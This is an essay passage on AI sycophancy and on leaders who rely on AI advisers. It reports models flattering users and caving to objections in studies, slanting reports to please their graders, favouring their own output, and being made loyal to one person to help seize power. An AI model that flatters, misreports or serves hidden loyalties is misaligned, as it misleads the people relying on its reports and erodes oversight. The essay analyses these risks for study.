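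In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the formal tests, which looked good, and to a trial in which users seemed to like the model, and released it.

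Several groups measured the tendency that year:

- Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, objected to the answers of three leading models on mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In about 15% of cases they moved to a wrong answer.
- Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove theorems that they had quietly altered to be false. GPT-5, the best performer, went along with the false theorem 29% of the time.
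- Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated them as better.

The models in these studies are now old, and developers have worked on reducing sycophancy. OpenAI said that in its own targeted tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. The last finding is a more lasting worry because it concerns people. A chief executive who can pick among several models may well settle on the one that agrees with him and believe he chose it for its judgement.

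Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as training by reward goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over the user's instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. Altman could then be reading reports slanted to satisfy a scoring rule he has never seen, rather than to please him.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines models' tendency to rate their own text above text by people or other models, even when human judges think the two equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing. If a leader asks a model to choose between his staff's plan and its own, it may favour its own for reasons unrelated to quality.

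A leader can test a model for flattery in ways that he can't test a general. Saddam had to guess which of his officers were flattering him. A leader who uses a model can give it the same readiness report twice, with a note on one copy that he thinks the army is ready and a note on the other that he doubts it. If the two summaries differ, he has learned in a few minutes that the model tells him what he wants to hear. He can repeat the test a thousand times without frightening anyone.

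But the test only catches deference to the leader. It won't reveal an error that the model makes regardless of what he believes. If every department uses the same model to write its reports, that error may appear in all of them. Agreement among the reports would then be weak evidence that they are right, like agreement among five agencies that copied one another.

### Replacing the people who might object

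A leader with good enough AI might not need many of his staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that these people sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that restraint, particularly if developers had made the systems loyal to one person. Davidson and his colleagues count the heads of AI companies among the people who might exploit this.

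An employee who can refuse an order can usually also give a warning. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most powerful AI. Altman has some reason to listen, because he would struggle to replace them. If AI could do their jobs, he would have much less to lose by ignoring their petition.

AI could also make a leader better informed. An AI system that no rival could bribe might be both competent and loyal, so a ruler would no longer have to trade one for the other by hiring men like Barzan. He would then get accurate reports while facing fewer people willing to tell him no. This assumes that his AI was trained to be truthful, and a ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news might well train his AI not to report it.

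Human refusal has a mixed record as a safeguard. Kozak's friends say he refused to demand Ukraine's surrender but then demanded it. In 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to resign, which brought their chief executive back.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to instruct their models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Embedded evaluators would be well suited to these checks if the company lets them examine the models it keeps for itself.

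AI developers still depend on people. METR's account of Anthropic in October 2026 mainly describes AI helping researchers, with early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training. When METR asked what had sped up the company's research, one researcher said the biggest factor was probably hiring.
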